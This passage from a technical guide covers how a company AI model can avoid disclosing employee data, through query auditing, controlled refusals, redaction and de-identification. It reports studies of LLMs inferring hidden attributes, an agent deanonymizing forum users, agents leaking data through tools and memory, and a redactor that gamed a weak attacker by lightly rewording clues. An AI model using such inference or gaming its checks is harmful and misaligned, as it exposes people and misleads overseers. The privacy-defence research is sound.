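| Wu and colleagues, ε = 1 | 17% | 63% |
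| Wu and colleagues, ε = 10 | 39% | 78% |
| Sun and colleagues, ε = 1 | 40% | 83% |
| Sun and colleagues, ε = 10 | 51% | 85% |
| Retrieval without protection | 60% | 85% |

This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to company files. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 79% of the questions without looking anything up, but it would be able to answer almost none about the firm's staff that way. Wikipedia also tends to repeat a fact in many articles, which helps methods that rely on agreement, but a fact about the firm may appear in only one email.

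*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports tests on real company emails from Enron using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, was 3.31 without retrieval and 2.87 with unprotected retrieval, which leaked 13 items under a repeated-query attack. One differentially private method leaked nothing at ε = 1, but its perplexity was 42.17, far worse than with no retrieval. At ε = 10, the same method still leaked nothing and its perplexity was 2.96, close to that of unprotected retrieval, but an ε that large guarantees very little privacy.

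The guarantees in this research usually cover one document, but a person may appear in many. If Maria appears in 20 documents, a guarantee of ε = 10 for each document becomes, in the worst case, ε = 200 for her. A firm that wants to protect people would have to know which documents concern each person and limit how many of them the system uses.

### When the right answer is one person's record

Adding noise can't help when Tom asks when Maria will be back, because a correct answer depends entirely on her record. Differential privacy requires the assistant's answer to be about as likely with that record as without it. Suppose Maria is due back on 20 March, and without her record the assistant would give that date 1% of the time by chance. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, it may give the date at most 2.7% of the time with her record. At ε = 5, the limit rises to about 99.3%, but the guarantee then gives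 the date almost no protection.

The limit is even stricter for showing a source. If Maria's leave letter doesn't exist, the probability that an assistant displays it is zero. As Zhang points out, the definition then allows the system to display the letter, when it does exist, with a probability of at most δ, whatever the value of ε. At δ = 0.0001, that is at most once in 10,000 attempts, so an assistant that links to its sources can't offer this guarantee for them.

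For questions like these, the firm has to decide whether Tom may know the answer, and the assistant should then either give him the exact date or decline. The same applies to many questions that sound statistical. If Tom asks how many people in Payments are away on Thursday, the true answer is one, but the noise at ε = 1 would change it by about one person on average, so he couldn't use it to plan a call. The firm should treat this as a question about six individuals and decide whether he may see their leave dates.

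## Checking each answer against earlier answers

The database released both Payments totals because it checked each query separately. Query auditing also checks whether an answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something protected. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) explains that ordinary access controls can't do this because they decide who may read what but keep no history of what each user has already learned. The paper describes two sets of facts, those a user knows and those the user must not know. Every answer enlarges the first set, and the database has failed once the two sets overlap.

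An offline auditor checks a finished list of queries and answers for disclosures. As Shmatikov notes in the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, this detects a breach only after it has happened. An online auditor checks each query as it arrives and denies it if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would disclose protected information. The firm could use an offline audit to review what the assistant told Tom last month, and an online audit to stop it from telling him too much in future.

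### Auditing totals

Comparing queries in pairs can miss disclosures that come from combining more than two answers. Dobkin and colleagues give an example with nine political donors and twelve totals, such as donations from the steel industry or from Republicans. Each total covers three donors, so subtracting one total from another never isolates a single person. But someone with all twelve totals can calculate every donor's contribution.

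Chin and Ozsoyoglu's algorithm for sums, called Audit Expert, checks all combinations at once. Adam and Wortmann (1989), in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, describe how it represents a user's knowledge as a table of zeros and ones. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give each person a column. Write each answered query as a row, with a 1 for everyone it covers and a 0 for everyone else.
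2. When a new query arrives, add its row provisionally.
3. Simplify the rows as in solving simultaneous equations, by subtracting multiples of one row from another, until each row starts with a 1 in a column where all other rows have a 0.
4. If any simplified row has only one entry that isn't 0, the user could calculate that person's value. Deny the query and delete its row. Otherwise, answer the query and keep the row.

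For the two Payments totals, the calculation takes one subtraction:

| Query | Lead | Maria | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payments without its lead | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference has a single 1, in the lead's column, so the software denies the query for the team without its lead, without looking at any salary. The same check stops the manager who asks for the Payments total in March and again in April after somebody has left, because the April row has a 0 for that person. But if everyone gets a raise in between, each new salary needs a new column. The software would then allow the April query, even though the difference between the two totals would still be a good estimate of the salary of the person who left.

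Audit Expert checks each new query in time proportional to at most the square of the number of records. For 200 staff, that is roughly 40,000 simple steps, which a modern computer finishes in less than a millisecond. Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing was practical except for a dedicated database with few users and one confidential attribute, but they were writing about the computers of 1989. The table also stays small, because a total that follows from earlier totals needs no new row, and 200 salaries allow at most 199 independent rows before someone's salary becomes computable.

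The order of the queries is a bigger problem. If Tom first asks for the total for the team without its lead, the software answers, and then it has to deny him the total for the whole team, which he probably needs more. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that giving users as much harmless information as possible is NP-complete, which means nobody knows an algorithm that always solves it efficiently. An assistant could make this worse by running an unneeded exploratory query that blocks a useful one later. The firm can keep its standard totals available by entering them in the table at the start, as though everyone had already received them.

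Audit Expert also stops only exact disclosure. It will release the total of two people's salaries to either of them, unless the firm adds a row for what that person already knows, starting with their own salary. In *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, Lu, Li and colleagues track the lowest and highest value each person could have, given all the answers so far, to stop close estimates as well. Their method updates these limits after each query instead of recalculating them from the whole history, and the database can deny a query that would narrow someone's range too far.

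Adam and Wortmann thought combined totals might be less dangerous than they look, because a snooper has to know exactly who is in each group, and users rarely know this in most practical applications. But in a firm of 200, anyone can look up who works in Payments.

### Maximums and yes-or-no facts

Other kinds of query need different rules. Suppose the database gives the highest bonus in a group. It returns 9,000 for Ana and Ben, and 4,000 for Ana and Cem. Ana's bonus can't be more than 4,000, so Ben's must be 9,000.

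Shmatikov gives the general rule, which comes from Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan. The lowest answer among the queries that cover a person is an upper limit on that person's value. If a query covers exactly one person whose limit equals its answer, that person's value is known exactly. Here the limits are 9,000 for Ben and 4,000 for both Ana and Cem. Ben's value is therefore known to be 9,000, but nobody can tell which of Ana and Cem has the value 4,000.

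Yes-or-no facts are harder to audit than salaries because there are so few possible values. Let *x*, *y*, *z* and *w* be 1 if each of four employees has taken medical leave this year and 0 if not. The database answers three counts:

*x* + *y* + *w* = 1

*y* + *z* = 1

*x* + *z* = 1

Audit Expert would allow all three counts because these equations would have infinitely many solutions if the four values could be any numbers. One solution is *x* = *y* = *z* = ½ and *w* = 0. But the values can only be 0 or 1. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal, and if both were 1, *w* would have to be −1. So *x* and *y* are 0, *z* and *w* are 1, and the three counts together reveal the medical leave status of all four people.

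*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues proved this auditing problem coNP-complete. An algorithm that solved every case in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. Some cases are still quick to solve. For a team of six, software can try all 64 combinations of yes and no.

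Jonsson and Krokhin also studied when software can efficiently check whether answers narrow a value to a few possibilities. For some types of query, software can efficiently check whether anyone could work out the exact value, but checking whether they could narrow it to two possibilities is coNP-complete. A firm that wants to prevent good guesses as well as exact disclosure may therefore need a slower audit.

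As a quick test, the software looks for a partner for each person, meaning somebody with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same queries. If Maria has taken medical leave, Ben hasn't, and every count includes both or neither, swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged. If everyone has such a partner, the answers reveal nobody's value. Some safe queries fail this test, so the database would deny more queries than it has to.

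### How a denial can reveal the answer

An online auditor can reveal a secret by refusing to answer. Shmatikov describes an example by Kobbi Nissim in which a database reports that three people's bonuses, measured in thousands, add up to 15. Somebody then asks for the highest of the three. If it is 7, the answer exposes nobody, because any of the three could have it. If it is 5, all three bonuses must be 5, since otherwise they couldn't add up to 15. An auditor that looks at the true answer before deciding would deny the query only in the second case, so anyone who knows how the auditor works can conclude from the denial that all three bonuses are 5.

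A denial can also become harmful later. In another of Nissim's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anybody locate a value to within 1. It denies a query for the sum of the first two values, which reveals that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then reports that the second and third values add up to 50. The second value can't be near 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. An auditor that records only the queries it answered will miss this disclosure.

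Denying some harmless queries at random as well doesn't prevent the leak, according to Xiong's lecture slides, *Statistical Databases*. The software also has to remember which queries it denied at random and recognise them when somebody rewords them. In *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) instead calculate everything that a denial reveals and include it when auditing later queries. Their method handles a mixture of sum, maximum and minimum queries.

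In 2005, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a cleaner solution called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to deny a new query using only that query and the earlier queries and answers, without looking at the new answer. The user could run the same procedure and predict every denial, so they learn nothing new from a denial. To be safe, the auditor denies a query if any possible dataset consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer reveal someone's value.

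Audit Expert is already simulatable because its table contains no salaries. For other queries, the requirement blocks some useful answers. After releasing the total of 15, a simulatable auditor must always refuse to give the maximum, because the three bonuses could all be 5, and the answer would then reveal each one. It must refuse even if the bonuses are 3, 5 and 7 and the answer would be harmless.

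A simulatable auditor has to deny far more questions when the data are yes-or-no facts. If it must prevent all exact disclosure, it has to deny even the first count, because any count might equal the size of the group and so reveal that everyone in it has taken medical leave. Shmatikov suggests that an auditor of such data should consider the actual values, but its denials could then leak information again. If the firm wants to publish how many staff have taken medical leave, it would do better to add noise or release one fixed figure for a large group.

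### When the assistant declines to give a reason

The same problem arises without any arithmetic. Suppose the firm instructs its assistant to withhold sensitive information. Tom asks why Ben is away, and the assistant says he is on holiday. Tom then asks about Maria, and the assistant says it can't share that for privacy reasons. The assistant has followed its instruction, but Tom now knows that the reason for Maria's absence is sensitive.

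The refusal gives this away because the assistant read the reason for leave before deciding. To make the decision simulatable, the firm can base it only on the field and the recipient. The assistant then declines to give Tom anybody's reason for leave, even when the reason is a holiday. He loses some harmless answers, but he seldom needs them to plan a call.

Refusals also have to use the same wording each time. A model that has read "chemotherapy" as the reason for someone's leave may decline more gently than one that has read "skiing", so the software should supply a fixed sentence. Blocking the assistant's access to the leave-reason column is safer still, because its refusals then can't depend on the column's contents.

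Exceptions weaken the rule. If the firm lets staff choose to share their reasons, and nearly everyone with a harmless reason does so, a refusal will again suggest illness.

### Auditing facts instead of figures

Most of what the assistant sends consists of names, dates and short statements, for which there is nothing to add up. Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008), in *Auditing SQL Queries*, audit such answers against a forbidden view, one whose contents must stay confidential. In this firm, the forbidden view could pair each name with a leave reason:

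```sql
SELECT name, leave_reason FROM personnel;
```

Suppose the assistant answers one question by retrieving the names and leave start dates of the Payments team, and another by retrieving the start dates and reasons for leave without names. Neither result pairs a name with a reason. But if only Maria's leave started on 12 January, anyone with both lists can match them by date and learn why she is on leave. An auditor that checks each query separately finds nothing wrong, so Motwani and colleagues check whole batches of queries together.

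Motwani, Nabar and Thomas (2008) compare several definitions of a suspicious batch of queries, which differ in how much they detect and how long they take to check. An earlier version of the paper (2007) showed that one definition is NP-hard to check and another takes polynomial time. The 2008 version adds a weaker form of the NP-hard definition that can be checked efficiently for a large class of queries, either after they have been answered or before each answer is given.

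Controlled query evaluation protects secrets that a user could otherwise deduce by logic. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet introduced it in 1983, and Biskup and Bonatti later developed the theory. As Biskup and Weibert describe it in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, a policy lists the potential secrets, and a log for each user records what that user presumably knows. A censor checks whether the log plus the new answer would imply a secret. If so, the system refuses to answer or gives a false answer.

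Suppose Tom knows that the firm grants three kinds of leave: holiday, parental and medical. The potential secret is that Maria is on medical leave, and the censor may only refuse.

| Tom's question | True answer | Response | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Maria on leave? | Yes | Yes | Holiday, parental or medical |
| Is she on holiday? | No | No | Parental or medical |
| Is she on parental leave? | No | Refusal | Parental or medical |

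The censor can't answer the last question truthfully, because "no" would leave medical leave as the only possibility. It must also refuse when the true answer is "yes", or Tom could read every refusal as a "no". Tom therefore gets the same refusal when he asks about a colleague who is on parental leave, although the truth would reveal no secret.

Even "I don't know" can be unsafe. Suppose HR has left the reason blank for some staff. If the assistant says "I don't know" whenever the reason is blank, Tom can infer from each refusal that a reason is on file. Biskup and Weibert show that a secure censor sometimes has to refuse even when the answer is unknown. Their censor uses three kinds of extra refusal to block such deductions, and they prove that fewer would not be enough.

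Their standard of confidentiality requires that, for every potential secret, there is another possible database in which the secret isn't true and which would have produced the same responses throughout. This guarantees that Tom can never be certain of a secret, but it doesn't account for probability. If nine out of ten refusals in the firm concern illness, Tom will guess that Maria is ill and usually be right, while the censor still classifies her secret as safe. This is another reason to refuse every request for a leave reason, not just those the standard requires the censor to refuse.

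The amount of computation the censor needs depends on how complicated the facts and rules are. *Secrecy-preserving Query Answering for Instance Checking in EL* (Tao, Slutzki and Honavar, 2015) gives a polynomial-time method for EL, a simple logic for describing categories and relationships. The method answers "yes" only if the statement is true and the answer, combined with all earlier ones, doesn't let the user deduce a secret.

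*Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) describes a censor as a fixed set of answers that reveals no secret even when someone combines them all. A censor is optimal if adding any other answer would reveal a secret. If the assistant took every answer from the same safe set, the software wouldn't need to remember who had received which answers.

### Cover stories and honesty

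Tom notices when the assistant refuses, but a system that gives false answers can hide that there is a secret at all, for instance by telling him that Maria is on a training course. Database researchers call such an answer a cover story. It might spare Maria some gossip, and people often tell small lies to protect a colleague's privacy.

Lying consistently is difficult, however. Suppose Tom knows that Maria is having either chemotherapy or an operation, and the system treats each as a secret. If it denies both, it contradicts what he knows and he will realise it is lying. A system that lies must therefore also protect every "either this or that" combination of secrets. Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, identify situations in which "yes", "no" and "I don't know" would all lead the user to a harmful conclusion. A system that combines lying with refusal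 can refuse in those situations and lie in the others.

Lies that work also have drawbacks. Biskup and Weibert point out in their paper on refusal that doctors and nurses need reliable information to choose the right medication. An office assistant rarely puts anyone's life at risk, but people still act on what it tells them. Tom might ask Maria to present what she learned on the course, and she would then have to correct the story or play along with a lie she never agreed to. Once staff discover that the assistant lies about leave, they have good reason to doubt its other answers, including its reports on what it has disclosed.

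The lie also gains the firm very little, because if the assistant declines to give anybody's reason for leave, Tom learns nothing from a refusal. Biskup (2000) similarly concluded in *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* that when users don't know which facts are secret, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

The firm should therefore rule out cover stories and choose its refusals carefully. The assistant would be lying if it said "I don't know why Maria is away" when the reason is in its context. If the firm has blocked the column that lists reasons for leave, the assistant can truthfully say "I don't have access to reasons for leave" about any employee. It can also tell Tom that Maria is back on 20 March, which is what he needs for his planning.

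### A disclosure record for the assistant

To check combinations over weeks of conversation, the assistant's software needs something like Biskup and Weibert's user log. This disclosure record lists, for each recipient, what that recipient has already received. Part of Tom's record might look like this:

| Date | About | Information | Form in which Tom received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Maria | Return date | Exact day |
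| 2 March | Maria | Leave reason | Refused under the rule for all staff |
| 5 March | Payments, 6 people | Salary total | Exact, with the row 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 9 March | Payments, 6 people | Names of those free on Thursday | Full list, in an email also sent to two others |

The precision of each recorded answer matters because "in March" reveals less than "on 20 March". The record should also note the table and columns behind each answer, as in the lineage records for shared memory, so that an auditor can recognise a result calculated from salaries. For totals, the record doesn't need the answers themselves, since Audit Expert uses only the zeros and ones that show whose values each total includes.

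Biskup and Weibert start each log with general facts that the user presumably knows. For Tom, these would include the staff directory, the membership of each team and his own salary. Biskup and Weibert's log leaves out refusals, which is safe because their censor's refusals reveal no secrets. Nissim's example of the three values shows that secrets can leak when an auditor without this property ignores its denials. An assistant can't guarantee that its refusals reveal no secrets, so its record should include them.

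The firm also has to decide whose earlier answers to check when the assistant queries the database. If all queries run under the assistant's own account, the database can't distinguish Tom's questions from anyone else's, and a question from Sales may block an answer he needs. The software should therefore attach the name of the person asking to every query. It should also check the recipients' earlier answers before sending a message, because the recipients may not be the person who asked. An HR officer may see both Payments totals, but if Tom has already received one, the assistant must not email him the other.

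#### Matching different wordings

Audit Expert works on exact queries, but an assistant writes sentences, which can convey the same fact in different words. Tom may learn the same return date from "Back on 20 March", "away for two more weeks" or "she'll miss the planning meeting but not the launch". A search for repeated words would miss this, so the record should store each fact in a standard form that gives the person, the type of information and the value.

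The most reliable way to get this form is to take it from the database. If the software fetched Maria's return date and the assistant used it in the reply, the software can log that field however the model phrased the sentence. For answers based on documents, a second model would have to extract the facts, and it will sometimes miss a hint such as the one about the planning meeting. The database guarantees require a complete and correct log, so they no longer hold when the log depends on a model to extract the facts.

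When the software can't determine whether two statements give the same fact, it should record them as separate facts. This may lead to an unnecessary refusal if the facts are the same, but merging two different facts would hide the second from the auditor, which could then allow a harmful combination.

Counting facts helps protect information that is sensitive only in bulk. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia describe a method that lets an organisation define a collection of such information and limit how much of it a user may obtain. The method also counts queries that don't resemble the protected collection but whose answers reveal small parts of it. The firm could use this approach for customer contacts. A salesperson might look up a few each day, but the assistant shouldn't gradually hand over the whole list, even if each request has a different purpose.

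A disclosure record is sensitive, since it shows what Tom asked and contains facts about Maria. Only the auditing software should read it, and it should stay out of the model's context because the assistant might quote it. The firm should keep entries after a conversation ends, because Tom still remembers the answer. It can delete an entry once the information no longer matters, which for Maria's return date might be a few weeks after she is back.

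#### Recipients who talk to each other

Keeping a separate record for each user fails if colleagues share their answers. Suppose Tom receives the Payments total and a colleague on his project receives the total without the lead. Neither record shows a problem, but together they can work out the lead's salary by subtraction. They may do this unintentionally, by pasting both figures into the same budget. Adam and Wortmann considered it infeasible for auditing to account for users who cooperate, and this was one of their main doubts about the method.

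A single record for the whole firm would solve the problem but make the assistant much less useful. With 200 salaries, all staff together could receive at most 199 independent totals, and the assistant would probably start denying requests long before that. Every employee would also be refused answers because of questions other people had asked.

A compromise is to group people who are likely to share information. Everyone on Tom's project could have a common record of earlier answers about salaries, and a message to a shared channel would be recorded as seen by every member. The groups will never be exactly right, since people change projects and have friends in other teams.

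For the most sensitive information, the firm can choose one set of salary totals, check with Audit Expert that the whole set reveals nobody's salary, and let the assistant give out only those totals. The firm then doesn't have to guess who talks to whom, because even if Tom and his colleague share their answers, they will have only totals that the firm has already checked together.

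## Removing sensitive details from what the agent sends

The firm can check a set of salary totals in advance, but not every email the assistant writes. Redaction removes sensitive details from a message, or makes them less precise, before the assistant sends it. The software has to find these details, decide which ones the recipient is allowed to see, change the text, and check what a reader could still work out.

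Suppose an HR officer is writing advice for the firm's managers on bringing staff back after a long absence, and asks the assistant to add a recent case without saying whose it is. The assistant finds this note:

> Maria, the tester in Payments, works part-time. She has been off since 12 January for chemotherapy and will be back on 20 March, at first for two days a week. Until then she should avoid anyone with a cold.

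### Finding the details

The simplest tools are patterns that match text in a fixed format, such as phone numbers and national ID numbers. In Maria's note they would find only the two dates. An entity recogniser, a model trained to label names, places, organisations and dates, would also find "Maria" and perhaps "Payments". Neither tool is likely to flag the warning about colds as a sign of a weakened immune system, but a language model probably would.

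*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of leaks in systems of several agents, compared these tools on 1,000 passages. Pattern matching and entity recognition found 18% of the leaks, while a small language model found 93%. The 18% overstates their performance, because nearly half of it came from artificial markers the researchers had planted in the data. Most leaks were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code.

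All the tools together found 93.4% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless passages. If only 20 passages in 1,000 contain a leak, the software will catch about 19 of them and raise about 47 false alarms. Staff would lose a lot of useful text if the software deleted everything it flagged.

### Deciding what this recipient may have

Tom and the managers need almost opposite things from the note:

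| Detail | Tom, who is planning a call | Managers, who are reading about a case |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's name | Keep | Remove |
| Job and team | Not needed, but harmless | Remove |
| Return date | Keep | Remove |
| Chemotherapy | Remove | Remove |
| Two days a week at first | Keep | Keep |
| Warning about colds | Remove | Remove |

The software has to hide what is wrong with Maria from Tom, and her identity from the managers. One fixed list of sensitive details can't do both. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) similarly argues that most existing methods don't account for a detail's purpose in the message, so they often remove useful content or leave clues in place. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) argues that no single strategy suits every kind of text and every threat. The firm should therefore write its rules by recipient and type of information, and use the language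 model only to match passages to those types.

### Three ways to change the text

For the managers, the software could redact the note in any of these ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | "[…], the tester in Payments, works part-time. She has been off since […] January for […] and will be back in […] March, at first for two days a week." |
| Coarsen | "A part-time employee in Operations has been off for about two months for medical treatment and will be back in spring, at first for reduced hours." |
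| Rewrite | "After a long absence, an employee can start with two days a week." |

Deleting Maria's name and the reason doesn't protect her here. She is the team's only tester, so "the tester in Payments, part-time, back in March" still identifies her. The gap after "for" also reveals that the reason was sensitive, as a refusal to answer can. Filling the gap with a label such as "[diagnosis]" would be worse, because it would reveal that the reason was medical.

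The coarsened version is better because Operations (Payments and Support together) has 41 people. But few of them work part-time, and probably only one has been away since January, so the managers could still identify that person even though a stranger couldn't.

The rewritten version keeps the advice and leaves out the individual case. It is the safest of the three versions, and the managers lose little useful information. However, a model that rewrites text can also invent details. If it replaces chemotherapy with a broken leg, the firm has given its managers false information, so the final check has to cover false statements as well as sensitive ones.

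### Two standards from HIPAA

HIPAA's regulations, from which the firm can again borrow, define when health information no longer counts as identifiable. They give two standards, which appear in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (the eCFR is the US government's online code of regulations). Under the Safe Harbor method, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the person or to their relatives, employers or household members:

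1. names
2. places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postcode if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
3. all parts of dates except the year, and exact ages over 89
4. phone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
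13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person.

Safe Harbor would remove Maria's name and reduce both dates to the year, which means removing even "back in March". The list doesn't include job titles, but a unique one falls under the last item. The 2012 *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the example of a free-text note that describes a patient as Executive Vice President of the state university. The organisation must remove that description. The phrase "the tester in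 Payments" is just as specific within the firm.

The guidance also describes a researcher who would recognise a relative's record in the data by its particular series of operations. An organisation that knows this can't rely on Safe Harbor, even if it has removed everything on the list. Most of the firm's managers could recognise Maria in the same way.

The alternative is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying anyone is very small, and document why. The expert must consider the information both alone and combined with whatever else the recipient can reasonably obtain. HHS sets no number for "very small" because the risk depends on the data and the recipient. Some experts certify data only for a limited time because technology and the other information available change.

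This standard suits the firm better than a fixed list because it accounts for what colleagues already know. A privacy officer could review the template for a message the assistant sends every month, though no expert can review every email.

### Counting who still fits

The firm can make "could identify" more precise by counting how many people fit the remaining details. Job, team, hours and return date are quasi-identifiers, which don't name anyone but together narrow down who the person could be. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that sex, birth date and postcode together single out 63% to 87% of the US population.

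A table is *k*-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least *k* records. Latanya Sweeney set out this test in 2002. Suppose HR wants to release three leave records without names:

| Original details | Coarsened details |
|---|---|
| Payments, part-time, back on 20 March | Operations, part-time, back in January–March |
| Support, part-time, back on 27 February | Operations, part-time, back in January–March |
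| Support, part-time, back on 6 March | Operations, part-time, back in January–March |

Each original combination is unique, so *k* is 1. After coarsening, all three records look the same and *k* is 3.

This doesn't help Maria if all three people are away for the same reason. Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore proposed *l*-diversity in 2006. In its simplest form, it requires every group of matching records to contain at least *l* different values of the sensitive field:

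| Group of matching records | Leave reasons | *k* | *l* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, part-time, back in January–March | Medical, medical, medical | 3 | 1 |
| Operations, any hours, back in January–March | Medical, medical, medical, parental, holiday | 5 | 3 |

Anyone who knows that Maria is in the smaller group learns that she is on medical leave. If she were in the larger group, her leave could have any of three reasons, although "medical" would still be the best guess. The test also doesn't account for what the values mean. If the three part-time records listed chemotherapy, radiotherapy and cancer surgery, *l* would be 3, but a reader would still learn that Maria has cancer.

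Both tests work poorly on free text because they require every record to have the same columns and someone to have decided which columns are quasi-identifiers. A note has no columns, and almost any remark in it can help identify someone. Most notes also describe one person using details that no other note repeats, so *k* would nearly always be 1 unless the software removed almost everything.

The software can still make a rougher count by taking the details it recognises in a draft, such as team, hours and month of return, and checking how many of the 200 staff match them in the personnel database. If only one person matches, it should stop the message. But five matches don't prove that the text is safe, because the recipient may notice another detail that the software missed.

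### What a reader can infer from the rest

Language models have made such details much easier to exploit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, age, income and occupation. In an invented example, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. On the real comments, GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes that human labellers had established with reasonable certainty. The researchers estimated that the models cost about a hundredth as much as the labellers.

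Some of those users had stated the answer outright, so the figure overstates how much GPT-4 inferred. The researchers therefore removed names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with a commercial Microsoft Azure tool and tested GPT-4 again. It still identified location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every place. Removal works best on the attributes that are easiest to spot, which a careful person would have caught anyway. Accuracy on these fell from 85.0% to 43.9%, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on attributes that took more reasoning.

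More recent tests had similar results. Oh and colleagues redacted 675 court judgments and online texts with four methods and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer what it could about each person in them. In some cases, a method masked over 90% of the personal details but protected only 33% of the information from inference. Their 15 categories of information include a person's sex, which a single "she" reveals, so not all of the recovered information was sensitive.

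Oh and colleagues also found that methods designed to protect one main person left the others in the text more exposed. Suppose a message contains ten facts about Maria and two about Ben, who is covering for her. After redaction, a reader can still infer one fact about Maria and both facts about Ben. Redaction has protected 9 of the 12 facts, or 75%. But it has protected 90% of Maria's facts and none of Ben's, so the average per person is only 45%. The per-person average is the better measure for a firm that owes Ben the same protection as Maria.

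An agent can also infer a person's identity from text that doesn't name them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, summarised the posts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed names, handles and personal links. An agent with web search then identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to LinkedIn themselves, and the researchers say they were much easier to identify than most anonymous users. In a harder test, the researchers used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists they tried, though they could confirm the matches only by judgement. The firm should expect similar searches if it publishes Maria's case outside, while colleagues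 inside the firm could recognise her without searching.

### Anonymising with a language model

The ability to infer hidden details can also help remove them. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024) describes a method with two roles, which one model can play in turn:

1. The attacker reads the text, guesses the protected attributes and gives its reasons.
2. The anonymiser rewrites the passages that led to those guesses.
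3. The attacker tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it can infer nothing more or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

For the note about Maria, the attacker might first point to "tester in Payments" and then, after that is removed, to the absence since January. The loop also catches clues that each reveal the same fact on their own. In the paper's example, somebody writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. Masking one age hides half of the sensitive text, but the other still reveals how old the person is.

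The researchers compared this loop, using GPT-4, with the Azure tool:

| | Attributes the attacker still inferred | Readability (0–1) | Meaning kept (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 86.7% | – | – |
| Entity removal (Azure) | 66.3% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 41.6% | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The inference figures come from 426 real Reddit profiles, with five rounds of rewriting. The other scores come from 50 people who read a separate set of invented comments, with one to three rounds. Rewriting was better on every measure, but more than 40% of attributes could still be inferred, and the text lost more of its meaning with each round (0.79, 0.73 and 0.67). That may be acceptable for casual comments, but a work message might lose the date Tom asked for, so the software should compare each rewrite with the list of facts he needs.

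The loop needs a capable model, and if an outside company runs that model, the firm must send it Maria's diagnosis to have the diagnosis removed. Running the loop on a small local model avoids this, but according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), such models are prone to destroying most of the text's usefulness. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, specifically to remove private information. It removed substantially more than the loop did with models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a comparable or better overall balance of privacy and usefulness. It ran entirely on the user's device, at about 1% of the cost of the GPT-4o system whose output it was trained on.

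When training their model, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh at first penalised it only when a weak attacker guessed an attribute correctly. The model learned to keep the clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still guess the attribute. In the note about Maria, this would be like changing "chemotherapy" to "a course of infusions". The researchers then penalised any confident guess, right or wrong, so the model had to delete the clue. They also had to require a minimum length, because a nearly empty text reveals nothing. A firm that tests its own redaction should use an attacker model stronger than the model that did the rewriting.

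### What a filter on the final reply misses

Even perfect redaction of the reply leaves the assistant's other channels open:

| Channel | How Maria's diagnosis could escape |
|---|---|
| Search string | The assistant types "return to work after chemotherapy, Maria, Payments" into an outside search engine |
| Tool argument | It explains her absence in the notes of a calendar invitation |
| Memory | It saves "Maria: chemotherapy until 20 March" and retrieves this for another user |
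| Message to another agent | It forwards the whole HR note to a scheduling agent that needs only the date |

Clicks can reveal things too, as the shopping agents showed.

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured some of these channels in a system with a coordinating agent and a worker agent. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, and ran them on five models, mostly from 2024. A typical task came with 29 sensitive fields and needed only three. In runs without an attacker, the final reply contained an unneeded field in 26.6% of runs, shared memory in 46.4%, and messages between the agents in 69.3%. In a smaller sample, which may include attacks, the agents put sensitive data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model.
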